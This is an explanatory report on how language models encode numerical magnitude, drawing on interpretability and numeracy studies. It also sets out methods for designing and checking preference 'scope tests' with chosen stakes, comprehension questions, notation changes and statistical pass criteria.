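In an encoding with logarithmic compression, pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart, so 10 is as far from 20 as 500 is from 1,000. Cacioli reports that AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found this spacing by identifying the main directions in which hidden states vary as the number changes. Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained linear probes to recover the number and concluded that models encode its value linearly.

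Cacioli argues that both results can be right. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can do well on it even though the overall spacing is logarithmic. More generally, both results can be right because a hidden state has thousands of entries, enough to hold N in one direction and ln(N) in another. A linear probe can pick out N even if N accounts for little of the overall variation, while distances between hidden states mostly reflect whatever varies most.

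The word "linear" can also mislead, because it describes the probe and not the scale. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number. Their success is evidence that the number's magnitude can be recovered on a logarithmic scale.

Other studies find circles. Levy and Geva (2025), again according to Cacioli, reported that models represent each digit separately on a circle, like a clock with ten hours on which 9 is next to 0. Some researchers describe a related code for the whole number, made of sine waves. For a wave that repeats every T numbers, the position of N is

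(cos(2πN ÷ T), sin(2πN ÷ T))

On a circle with period T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. With T = 1,000, the position goes round only once between 0 and 999, so it shows roughly how large the number is. A model can combine several such circles to identify the number exactly. Because our numerals are in base 10, circles for separate digits hold much the same information as waves with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000.

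Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested whether different models share this code. They compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies in the vectors for number tokens were the same in all of them. They then trained probes built from sine waves on hidden states from sentences about topics such as cooking and medicine. In most cases, the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate at recovering the exact value of numbers they had not been trained on. Probes trained on one layer also worked on most others; the main exceptions were the first and last layers.

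Waves alone would not produce logarithmic spacing. The distance between two numbers on a circle depends only on their difference, so 10 and 20 would be as far apart as 910 and 920. On a logarithmic scale, the first pair is about 63 times farther apart. A model can have both waves and logarithmic spacing only if its hidden states contain something besides waves of constant size, which is quite possible. A probe that reads the waves accurately therefore gives little information about the overall spacing.

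Fu and colleagues found that periodic patterns in number representations don't always carry usable information about the numbers. They used Fourier analysis, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each period, and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. The peaks appeared in older word-vector methods and even in a plain table of how often each number occurs. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer, the design behind most current language models, trained on the same text. But a linear probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM any better than chance. A peak may therefore only reflect how often people write each number. Probes that work on numbers left out of their training are better evidence of usable information.

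The remaining account is that spelling affects how models represent numbers. Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), as Cacioli summarises them, found that models' representations mix numerical distance with edit distance, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. For example, 1000 and 10000 are only one edit apart, while 999 and 1000 are four edits apart. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that hidden states are distorted where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100. The number of tokens cannot explain any such distortion in Llama 3, because it uses a single token for each of those two numbers.

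A hidden state could therefore encode a number's size on a roughly logarithmic scale, its exact digits as waves, and some trace of its spelling. Any of these could affect a rating.

### Cacioli's test of Weber's law

Cacioli tried to measure both how language models space numbers internally and how they use that spacing. Weber's law, from the study of human perception, holds that the smallest difference people can notice between two magnitudes is a constant proportion of their size, called the Weber fraction. With a Weber fraction of 0.20, someone can just tell 100 from 120, or 1,000 from 1,200.

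One explanation for the law is efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited capacity should be most precise about the magnitudes most common in its input. In the simplest version, precision is proportional to frequency. If frequency falls as 1/N, summing the precision from 1 to N gives a scale proportional to ln(N). The exponent in Cacioli's count was −0.77, so the same sum gives a scale that grows roughly as N^0.23, which is strongly compressed but not quite logarithmic.

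Cacioli registered the hypotheses in advance and tested two main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For the numerical part, each model processed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, each in five simple sentences. Cacioli averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences, measured the distance between the averages for every pair of numbers, and tested whether the numbers' differences or ratios better predicted those distances. The study also covered durations and lengths.

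Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing at all 16 primary layers, the upper half of each network, for both language models and all three kinds of magnitude. At the best layers for Llama, logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distances between numbers, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for linear spacing. Cacioli also fitted power functions, in which an exponent of 1 means linear spacing and an exponent near 0 means logarithmic spacing. The exponent for numbers was about 0.01, so the spacing was even more compressed than the simple efficient-coding calculation predicts.

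The result does not seem to depend on tokenization. Llama 3 has a single token for 25 of the 26 numbers, while Mistral splits all of them, and both models showed the same spacing. Digit count had a separate effect but explained only 8 to 15 per cent of the variation in distances, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for logarithmic size. Shared digits could still contribute, since two numerals of the same length can have most of their digits in common or none.

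The results also do not rule out repeating, wave-like patterns. Cacioli planned to look for these only if the main statistical models fitted badly, which they did not. Such patterns would have been hard to see anyway, because 16 of the 26 numbers end in zero.

The models' behavior varied more than their spacing of numbers would suggest. Cacioli asked them which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger number. The larger number was between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was a later, exploratory addition.

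| Model | Overall accuracy | Weber fraction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral | 74.8% | 0.53 | not reported |
| Qwen | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

The estimates for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range, which Cacioli gives as 0.10 to 0.25. But the intervals are wide, and Llama's accuracy rose only from 75.2 per cent at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2 per cent at a ratio of 3. A system whose only problem was a Weber fraction of 0.20 should almost never get a threefold difference wrong. Llama probably made other kinds of error, such as failing to work out "three dozen".

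Mistral's errors depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Cacioli interprets its failure as a problem in turning the magnitude into an answer, since Mistral scored 50 per cent when it compared ordinary digits, apparently because it favoured one answer position. In another part of the study, however, both main models were close to perfect on digit comparisons, so the wording or layout of the prompt could explain the difference between the two results.

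The mismatch was starker for durations and lengths. Both main models represented them with logarithmic spacing but compared them no better than chance. However, the questions mixed units, so a model might have to compare one year with 200 days, and a check confirmed that the spacing did not carry over from one unit to another. Cacioli had promised to repeat the work with all durations in seconds and all lengths in metres if this happened, but did not do so. The failure may therefore come from converting units rather than comparing magnitudes.

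In the most informative experiment for scope tests, Cacioli used a probe to find a direction along which a model's hidden states changed with the logarithm of the number. Cacioli then pushed the hidden states along this direction while the model compared two quantities, and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. Cacioli repeated this with random directions as a control.

At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic spacing was weak, the push moved the probability by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a random push. At layer 23, where the spacing was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. The paper gives this later effect as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another, but either would be small. In Mistral, the effect also fell, from 1.1 points in an early layer to 0.1 where the spacing was clearest.

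The clearest logarithmic scale in a model may have little effect on its answer. The evidence is exploratory, because the planned experiment used digit comparisons so easy that accuracy had no room to improve or decline. The direction found by the probe is also uncertain, because each hidden state in Llama has 4,096 entries, and with only 26 numbers a probe can fit them perfectly in many different ways. Later layers might also use magnitude in a form that pushing the hidden state in one direction would not change.

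Cacioli's study is good evidence that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters represent numbers up to 1,000 with logarithmic spacing, and weaker evidence about how they use that spacing. The study has one author, and only one of its three main hypotheses held in both main models. Cacioli did not test larger models or larger numbers. The link with efficient coding is a correlation, since Cacioli did not train models on text with different number frequencies.

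### Which stakes are likely to blur

If a model tells numbers apart by their ratio, it is most likely to confuse pairs in which the larger number is less than about 20 to 50 per cent above the smaller. Llama and Mistral might therefore not reliably distinguish 10,000 repetitions from 11,000. Adding the same 1,000 repetitions to a baseline of 100 would be much safer, because it multiplies the stakes by eleven.

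A tenfold increase is easy to detect even with a poor Weber fraction. At a Weber fraction of 0.20, any tenfold increase, such as from 10 to 100, spans about 12 just-noticeable steps. It spans about five at Mistral's 0.53 and more than two at 1.53, the top of Qwen's interval. The hundredfold range in the waterfowl survey would be even easier to detect.

Spelling and tokenization could cause a model to confuse large numbers that differ by a factor of ten, which logarithmic compression would keep well apart. Each tenfold increase from 2,000 to 200,000 adds a single zero, so the numerals are close in edit distance. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left also starts all of them with the same token. Cacioli's study only covers numbers up to 1,000, so it can't show whether these effects or logarithmic compression would be stronger at 200,000.

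Changing units between questions is another risk. If a model represents "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" differently, a test that compares 90 minutes of an unwanted task with three hours of it changes the wording as well as the amount. The follow-up is unfinished, so it is unclear how serious this problem is.

The strongest current models are less likely to confuse the numbers in any of these pairs when asked to compare them directly. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models, including GPT-5, and found that almost all compared and sorted numbers nearly perfectly. But in a scope test, the model usually sees one number per conversation and is asked for a rating. A model that can compare two numbers on request may not work out the size of either one when the question doesn't require it.

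Answers can still rise with N under logarithmic compression. Suppose a model stores N as ln(N), has aversion directly proportional to ln(N), and can express any answer. Going from 10 repetitions to 10,000 would multiply its aversion by ln(10,000) ÷ ln(10), which is 4, for an elasticity of 0.20. Going from 2,000 to 200,000 would raise its aversion by about 60 per cent, for an elasticity of 0.10. The second elasticity is well below the 1.0 of a proportional response but about five times that of the waterfowl offers.

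Compression can even help on a rating scale. Suppose a 1-to-7 scale has to cover one to a million repetitions. If the rating rose in proportion to the number of repetitions, 10 and 10,000 would both round to 1. If it rose by one point for every tenfold increase, they would get a 2 and a 5.

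## Choosing stakes the model can read, and checking that it reads them

A tester can avoid many reading failures by choosing numbers that language models handle well, and can then check with separate questions that the model under test handles them. Both steps depend on which number tasks current models get wrong, which varies with how much reasoning they can do before they answer.

### Where current models make errors

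At the start of 2025, researchers were still reporting that models made errors in very simple tasks. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025), which introduced the NumericBench test, listed failures in finding numbers in a text, doing arithmetic and comparing magnitudes. Dutulescu and colleagues mention a well-known example of models ranking 9.11 above 9.9.

Models released later in 2025 rarely make that kind of mistake in a direct comparison. Kreitner and colleagues gave eight of them 500 problems in each of nine tasks. The numbers ranged from tiny decimals to almost 10¹⁵, with up to 15 significant digits, and many lists contained numbers that began with the same digits, which makes them harder to put in order. The researchers told the models to give only the answer. Where a model allowed it, they ran the test with and without long reasoning, which is text the model writes to work through a problem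 before it replies. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Reasoning | Largest or smallest in a list | Which interval | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 98.8 | 92.4 | 14.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 100 | 100 | 97.8 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 100 | 99.6 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 100 | 100 | 42.2 | 48.0 |
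| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 99.8 | 81.4 | 20.2 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 99.8 | 99.8 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 99.4 | 76.0 | 15.6 | 13.6 |

The interval task is the closest of these to a preference test. The model is given one number and several ranges labelled with letters, and replies with the letter of the range that contains the number. Without reasoning, DeepSeek v3.1 picked the wrong letter almost one time in five, although it sorted whole lists with 99.6 per cent accuracy. It could evidently tell such numbers apart, so many of its errors probably arose in going from the comparison to the right letter.

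The division scores are very low, but Kreitner and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched to 15 digits. They also counted how many leading digits were right, and GPT-5's wrong answers at minimal reasoning averaged between three and four. Working out how many times larger 10,000 is than 10 takes far less precision. Even with that average, some answers could have been wrong by a factor of ten, which is the kind of error that would matter in a scope test.

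Newer models do better at arithmetic without visible working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, given ten examples, got 98.5 per cent of four-digit multiplications right this way.

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested language models on Number Cookbook, a set of 44 combinations of a basic task and a number format. For numbers of ordinary length, the exact scores were 76.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, 82.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.5 per cent for Gemini 3 at minimal reasoning. For longer numbers, they were 40.2, 50.0 and 63.4 per cent. All three models did better at tasks such as comparing, rounding and converting numbers than at calculation. These figures may be unreliable, because Gemini 3 at minimal reasoning scored only 26.4 per cent on a set of school word problems, which looks more like a fault in the reply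 format or the scoring than an inability to do the sums. The paper's bibliography also still contains a reminder to verify one of its entries.

Changing the form of a number causes errors that a test in plain digits would miss. For *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 simple word problems and restated their quantities without changing the amounts. The five open systems in the test were small or compressed to run on less memory. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. Each restated form covers a different mix of 1,000 of the problems, so small differences between columns mean little.

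| System | Original wording | Scientific notation | Smaller unit | Fraction | Percentage | Number in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5 | 90.2 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 99.7 |

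Mistral scored almost as well on problems with percentages (91.4 per cent) as on the same problems with decimals (91.6 per cent). It had more trouble converting units. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it multiplied correctly but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Of its 301 errors with converted units, 265 were wrong by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Testers often raise stakes by the same factors, so one such error could cancel the whole difference between two stakes.

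Models are also unreliable at comparing numbers written in different notations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. GPT-4.1 answered 94.2 per cent correctly, and seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 50 and 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was 100 per cent when both numbers had the same notation.

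### What reasoning changes

In many preference tests, the model must answer with a single letter or number, so scores it got using thousands of tokens of reasoning may not apply. At maximal reasoning, GPT-5 generated an average of 514 tokens per interval problem and 16,165 per division problem. At minimal reasoning, it generated 15 and 22, respectively.

More reasoning does not always help. When Ni raised Gemini 3's reasoning from minimal to high, its score rose from 63.4 to 85.0 per cent on longer numbers but fell from 92.5 to 86.4 per cent on ordinary ones. The average request at high reasoning used about 21 times as many tokens.

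A model with reasoning switched off may still work step by step in its visible answer. Gemini 3 at minimal reasoning generated no hidden reasoning but wrote answers averaging 169 tokens, compared with 38 at the high setting. In Atta-Duncan's unit problems, the Qwen systems, also with reasoning off, had median response lengths of 168 to 205 tokens, compared with 11 for Mistral. The systems differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that Mistral failed because it didn't write out its working, but "no reasoning" clearly covers quite different conditions. A preference test that allows only a one-letter answer prevents this visible working too.

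Limiting a model to a short reply is harmless when the task needs no intermediate steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited models to 32 tokens and still found 68 to 95 per cent accuracy on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests. A model probably needs no steps to recognise that 10,000 copies is a lot, but it does need them to work out the total time for 10,000 copies at four minutes each. If a scope test allows only a short reply, the tester should state the total in the question.

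### Choosing the stakes

The stakes should differ by much more than the smallest ratio the model can detect. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, accuracy fell sharply when two quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other (0.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experimental model that compared three-digit numbers. The model was right 97 per cent of the time when one number was half the other, and 68 per cent when they differed by a fifteenth. Stakes that differ by a factor of three at each step are therefore fairly safe, and a factor of ten is safer.

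Very large ratios, however, can take the test into a range where value has levelled off, or where a rating has already reached the top of its scale. They are also harder to believe. A model might reasonably doubt that anyone wants the same address copied out a million times, and rate the request as a joke.

Keeping one notation and one unit throughout avoids the conversion errors described above. In the quantity-comparison study, even changing "m" to "meter" affected overall accuracy, and mixing metric and imperial units tended to lower it. The notation should also be common. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that accuracy on otherwise identical problems dropped substantially when the numerals were in scripts or formats rare in training text.

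If all the stakes are written in the same form, the result applies only to that form. Holding the notation constant also doesn't help if the model misreads it at every level. And a unit that suits small stakes may be awkward for large ones. People say "ten minutes" but rarely "100,000 minutes", so the wording becomes stranger as the stakes rise.

Matching the number of tokens is harder. If a tokenizer gives every digit its own token, each tenfold increase adds a token, so numbers written in plain digits match only when they have the same number of digits. This limits the ratio between the largest and smallest to less than ten. The table gives some possible sets, written without commas.

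| Stakes | Highest ÷ lowest | Tokens, one per digit | Tokens, up to three digits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 300, 900 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1000, 3000, 9000 | 9 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 10, 100, 1000, 10000, 100000 | 10,000 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 |

Combining the first two sets can show whether the model is responding to the length of the numeral. From 100 to 900 the stakes rise ninefold and the numeral keeps its length, while from 900 to 1,000 they rise by only a ninth and the numeral gains a digit. If the rating barely moves over the first interval and jumps over the second, the model is probably responding to length. Matching tokens can exclude the large ratios that make a real difference in value easiest to see, so it isn't worth doing for a model that reads both long and short numerals correctly.

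Roundness is easier to match than frequency. The numbers 10, 1,000 and 100,000 are equally round, since each is a 1 followed by zeros, but larger numbers are rarer in text whatever their digits, and that rarity may matter. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) tested eight models for a "large-number effect" in school word problems. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, larger numbers lowered the odds of a correct answer under three prompt formats and had no clear effect under the two that asked for code.

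Round numbers have a drawback, because people use them loosely. In "I've told you a thousand times", "a thousand" just means "many", and a model trained on such sentences may read 1,000 the same way. A second set such as 37, 370 and 3,700 would show whether the response depends on roundness. Numbers familiar as dates, emergency numbers or error codes are best left out, because they carry associations unrelated to size. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives 911 and 101 as examples of digits that a model may treat as a number or as a string, depending on context.

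Several stake levels are better than two, because two high levels can miss the rise in a model's aversion if it has already levelled off. Levels of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would show both the rise and the levelling off. An odd point on an otherwise smooth curve can also reveal that the model misread one numeral.

Adding levels makes the test less efficient at estimating the slope of a straight line. If the response rises steadily with the logarithm of the stakes and the noise is the same everywhere, five equally spaced levels need twice as many responses as the two end points to estimate the slope with the same precision. Responses at the middle levels add information about the shape but less about the slope. Each level should also go in a separate conversation, because a model that sees all five at once can infer that the tester expects its ratings to rise, and spread them over the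 scale to match.

### Questions that check comprehension

After choosing the stakes, the tester gives the model a comprehension test with questions about the numbers. Each prompt should change only the final question of the scope test, keeping the same introduction, task description and reasoning allowance, and as similar a reply format as possible. If the scope test states that the model will copy out an address 10,000 times and requires a number from 1 to 7 as the reply, the comprehension test should keep that statement and also require a number. Passing after 500 tokens of reasoning doesn't show that the model can read the stakes when it must reply in one token.

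The questions are best asked in separate conversations from the ratings. Asking about the number just before the rating would draw the model's attention to the number and might make the scope test more sensitive. If the question comes after the rating, the rating may influence the answer.

One check is to show the model two versions of the task and ask which has more repetitions. Each pair should appear in both orders, because some models tend to choose the option in a particular position. In the mixed-notation experiment, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, regardless of the values. If the larger number had always come second, they would have seemed to compare numbers very well. Even with both orders, the question is fairly easy, and it shows two numbers side by side, whereas the scope test usually shows one.

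The tester can ask the model how many times larger one number is than the other, as well as which is larger, because a model could get the order right while treating the larger number as only "somewhat more". For 10 and 10,000 the answer is 1,000. A model can get this answer by counting zeros, so some of the questions should use pairs such as 300 and 9,600, where the answer is 32. The tester should decide in advance how close an answer must be. For that pair, an answer of 30 would show a good grasp of the ratio, while 3.2 or 320 would suggest an error in place value.

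Asking the model "How many were there?" tests whether it can retrieve the number from the prompt. The question can catch cases where the model has lost the number in a long prompt or confused it with another one. It is the weakest of these questions as evidence that the model registers magnitude, because a model can copy the digits of 10,000 without using the size of the number.

In a number-line task, the tester names the two ends of a line and asks where a number between them belongs. Psychologists use this task with people, and it shows that someone can recite a large number correctly and still misjudge its size. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to place numbers on lines with very large end points. About half placed them correctly. Nearly all the others put one million roughly halfway between one thousand and one billion, though it belongs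 about a thousandth of the way along.

One million would fall halfway along the line on a logarithmic scale, and *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that logarithmic judgements persist in educated people when they estimate or deal with large numbers. But Landy and colleagues found that the same people spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were successive marks on a ruler. Both patterns put one million at the halfway point, so telling them apart requires numbers on either side of it. The positions below are percentages of the distance from one thousand to one billion.

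| Number | Correct position | Logarithmic scale | Number names spaced evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.05 | 45 | 25 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 million | 50 | 95 | 75 |

The people who spaced the names evenly also tended to judge largely ineffective political strategies more favourably than those who placed the numbers correctly. This is a correlation, but it suggests that misjudging the size of a million can affect people's views on policy as well as where they place numbers on a line.

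The instructions to a language model must state that equal distances on the line stand for equal differences. Otherwise, a logarithmic placement would be a legitimate answer. The model may also calculate the position with a formula, which would demonstrate arithmetic more than a sense of size. Dividing the line into seven numbered ranges makes this less likely and matches the reply format of a 1-to-7 rating. With boundaries at 3, 30, 300, 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000, the stakes from 10 to 100,000 in the table above belong in ranges 2 to 6. This task is close to Kreitner and colleagues' interval task, on which several models did poorly without reasoning, so a model that fails should also be asked to name the range in words. If it can do that but picks the wrong digit, the problem is in how it gives its answer.

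The scoring needs as much care as the questions. Atta-Duncan told the systems to finish with a number and a unit, but the scoring program accepted 1.494e4 and rejected the more usual 1.494 × 10⁴. It originally marked between 0.5 and 34.7 per cent of the answers to problems in scientific notation as correct. Once it also accepted the second form, the range was 88.6 to 99.6 per cent. Some of Qwen's remaining failures were responses that reached the token limit.

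Scoring can also be too generous. *AI-rithmetic* asked for sums with the instruction "Write just the answer" and scored whichever string of digits in the reply was closest to the correct answer. Under this rule, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would pass if the correct answer were 1234. A tester should read a sample of the replies, especially the failures, before drawing conclusions about numeracy.

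### How many correct answers are enough

A model that answers ten questions correctly might still be wrong fairly often. One with a true accuracy of 95 per cent would get ten out of ten about 60 per cent of the time. A stricter rule is to require 59 correct answers out of 59. The chance of this at 95 per cent accuracy is

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

and it is smaller still at any lower accuracy. A perfect score therefore rejects an accuracy of 95 per cent or lower at the 5 per cent significance level. With 58 questions the chance would be 0.051, just too high.

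The rule requires a perfect score, but even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time has only a 55 per cent chance of getting one. A tester can allow an error or two by asking more questions, as long as they fix the number of questions beforehand.

| Questions | Errors allowed | Chance of passing at 95% accuracy | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% | 94% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% | 99.6% |
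| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% | more than 99.9% |

Going by Kreitner and colleagues' interval scores, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning would have about a 1 per cent chance of getting all 59 out of 59 right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at minimal reasoning would have about a 79 per cent chance. The numbers in that study were much more awkward than the 10 and 10,000 of an ordinary scope test, so both models would probably do better on an ordinary test.

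The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Asking one question 59 times with the randomness turned off would produce the same answer 59 times, so the questions need different pairs, orders and task descriptions. The calculation also fails if testers repeat the whole test until the model passes, because a model at 95 per cent accuracy has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

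A pooled score can hide a problem with one number. If the tester divides 59 questions among five levels, the highest level gets about 12. A model that misreads that level 10 per cent of the time, and makes no other errors, would still pass more than a quarter of the time. It is safer to ask 59 questions about the pair of stakes that matters most, usually the lowest and the highest, and to require a separate pass on each type of question. Even a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy on each of the four types would fail at least one type about a fifth of the time.

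The 95 per cent threshold is conventional, and it is stricter than necessary to rule out misreading as the cause of a flat result. If the model treats the larger number as the smaller one in some share of its answers, an elasticity calculated from average logarithms falls by the same share. Misreading 5 per cent of the time would reduce an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.475. The model would have to misread the number almost every time to produce a flat line, and a model that did so in the comprehension test would fail by a wide margin.

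### What a pass leaves open

Before a tester treats a flat result as evidence about a model's values, the model should pass a check that it reads the stakes correctly. Otherwise, it may simply have misread them. A model that fails the check may still encode a comparison of the sizes that it cannot state, but the tester should choose easier stakes or find the fault before interpreting the scope test.

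A pass shows only that the model can use the number when a question is about it. The model has to compare the quantities to answer "Which is larger?" reliably, but it can answer "How much would you dislike this?" from the words "copying out an address" alone. It might place 10,000 perfectly on a number line in one conversation and rate the copying task a 5 in the next without the task's size affecting the rating.

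Using the same wording and reasoning allowance in the check and the scope test narrows this gap but cannot close it, because the final question has to differ. Passing the check therefore makes it much less likely, but not impossible, that a flat result occurred because the model could not work out how large the stakes were.

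## Changing how the stakes are written and how the answer is given

A model can pass a comprehension test on the stakes and still give flat ratings. To narrow down the cause, a tester can write the same quantity differently and keep the answer format fixed, or keep the numerals and change the answer format. Notation should mainly affect how the model reads the stakes, and the format how it answers. If either change alters the slope of the answers against the stakes, that is evidence about where the model lost sensitivity to them.

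### One quantity in six notations

The table gives six ways to write a job of 10,000 copies.

| Form | Wording | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 copies | Nothing (the baseline) |
| Words | ten thousand copies | Sounds less exact |
| Scientific notation | 1 × 10⁴ copies | Sounds technical |
| Multiple of a familiar amount | 200 pages with 50 copies on each | Brings in pages |
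| Share of a total | a tenth of an order for 100,000 copies | Mentions a larger job |
| List of groups | ten batches of 1,000 copies | Suggests pauses between batches |

Suppose the notation affects only reading. The scope elasticity in each notation is then the reading elasticity for that notation, multiplied by the same two elasticities for valuing and answering. Those cancel when we compare notations:

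scope elasticity in digits ÷ scope elasticity in batches = reading elasticity in digits ÷ reading elasticity in batches

If a model has a scope elasticity of 0.1 with digits and 0.4 with batches, its reading elasticity for digits is a quarter of that for batches. Unless the model reads the differences as larger than they are when the stakes are written as batches, its reading elasticity for digits is at most 0.25, which is a serious reading fault.

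A model that reads every notation well should still have a low slope in all six if it gives little weight to the larger stakes or keeps its answers within a narrow range. A low slope in every notation is therefore evidence against a reading fault, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. If the slopes are all close to zero, the ratio above is meaningless because it divides one near-zero number by another.

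The tester should cross notations with stakes, so that each notation appears at several levels of stakes, and compare slopes instead of average ratings. A model might rate every job in scientific notation half a point higher because the notation sounds like laboratory work. That shift reflects tone and doesn't affect the slope. However, estimating the difference between two slopes as precisely as a single slope requires four times as many answers in total.

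Writing the same quantity in different notations also provides a null test. A job of 10,000 copies should get the same rating as a job of ten thousand copies. If switching from digits to words moves the average rating by 0.6 points, and raising the stakes from 10 to 10,000 moves it by 0.4, then notation affects the rating more than quantity does, and the scope result is hard to interpret.

A model should not pass just because the test finds no difference, since a small sample could miss one. The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say a quarter of a point on a 1-to-7 scale, and collect enough answers for the whole 95 per cent interval for the difference to fit within that margin. If ratings have a standard deviation of half a point, this takes at least 31 answers per notation, and more if the observed difference is not exactly zero. A model that answers 5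 to everything would also pass, so the same test should include another change that does move the ratings, such as a much nastier task.

Only notations that carry the same information belong in the null test. A share of a total adds the size of the whole order, and a model could reasonably give a tenth of a huge order more or less weight than a job that stands alone. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) calls such restatements perspectives and reviews experiments in which they improved people's recall, estimates and ability to spot errors. Its examples also show that the same sum can seem large or small depending on the comparison. A sum of $100 million is about 30 cents for each person in the United States, about the cost of a high-end private jet, or about 4 per cent of all the salaries in US baseball. A tester who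 uses a perspective should therefore keep the same reference object at every level of the stakes.

### Aids that made people more sensitive

Researchers on contingent valuation have long used this approach on people. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested whether pictures help people put a price on small risks. Payments varied with the size of the risk reduction in each of the three groups given a visual aid, but not in the group without one.

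Their preliminary results appear in *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The researchers recruited a national sample by telephone, mailed them the aids, and called back to interview them. Respondents considered buying a side-impact airbag that would cut their yearly risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. The starting risk was 2.5 in 10,000 in one version of the survey and 2.0 in 10,000 in the other, so the airbag removed twice as much risk in the first version. Respondents said yes or no to one price, and then to a higher or lower one.

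Two of the aids were ladders of familiar risks, such as dying in a fire, one with a logarithmic scale and the other with a linear scale. The third was a large sheet with 25,000 dots. The elasticities and intervals below are calculated from the coefficients and standard errors in the proceedings.

| Aid | Respondents | Payment for double the reduction ÷ payment for the single reduction | Scope elasticity | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
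|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 275 | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.36 to 1.53 |
| Logarithmic ladder | 264 | 1.65 | 0.72 | 0.16 to 1.28 |
| Linear ladder | 288 | 1.37 | 0.46 | −0.11 to 1.03 |
| None | 277 | 1.10 | 0.14 | −0.42 to 0.70 |

The response was nearly flat with no aid and nearly proportional with the dots, but the intervals are very wide and the difference falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. The linear ladder's effect was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero in these early data, though it was significant in the published paper.

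Many people misread small risks. In an earlier survey by Hammitt and Graham, described in the EPA proceedings, 32 per cent of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000, so it makes sense that a picture would help them. But Hammitt and Graham had also tried an analogy in words, comparing an annual risk of 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year, and it did not make payments more sensitive to the size of the risk.

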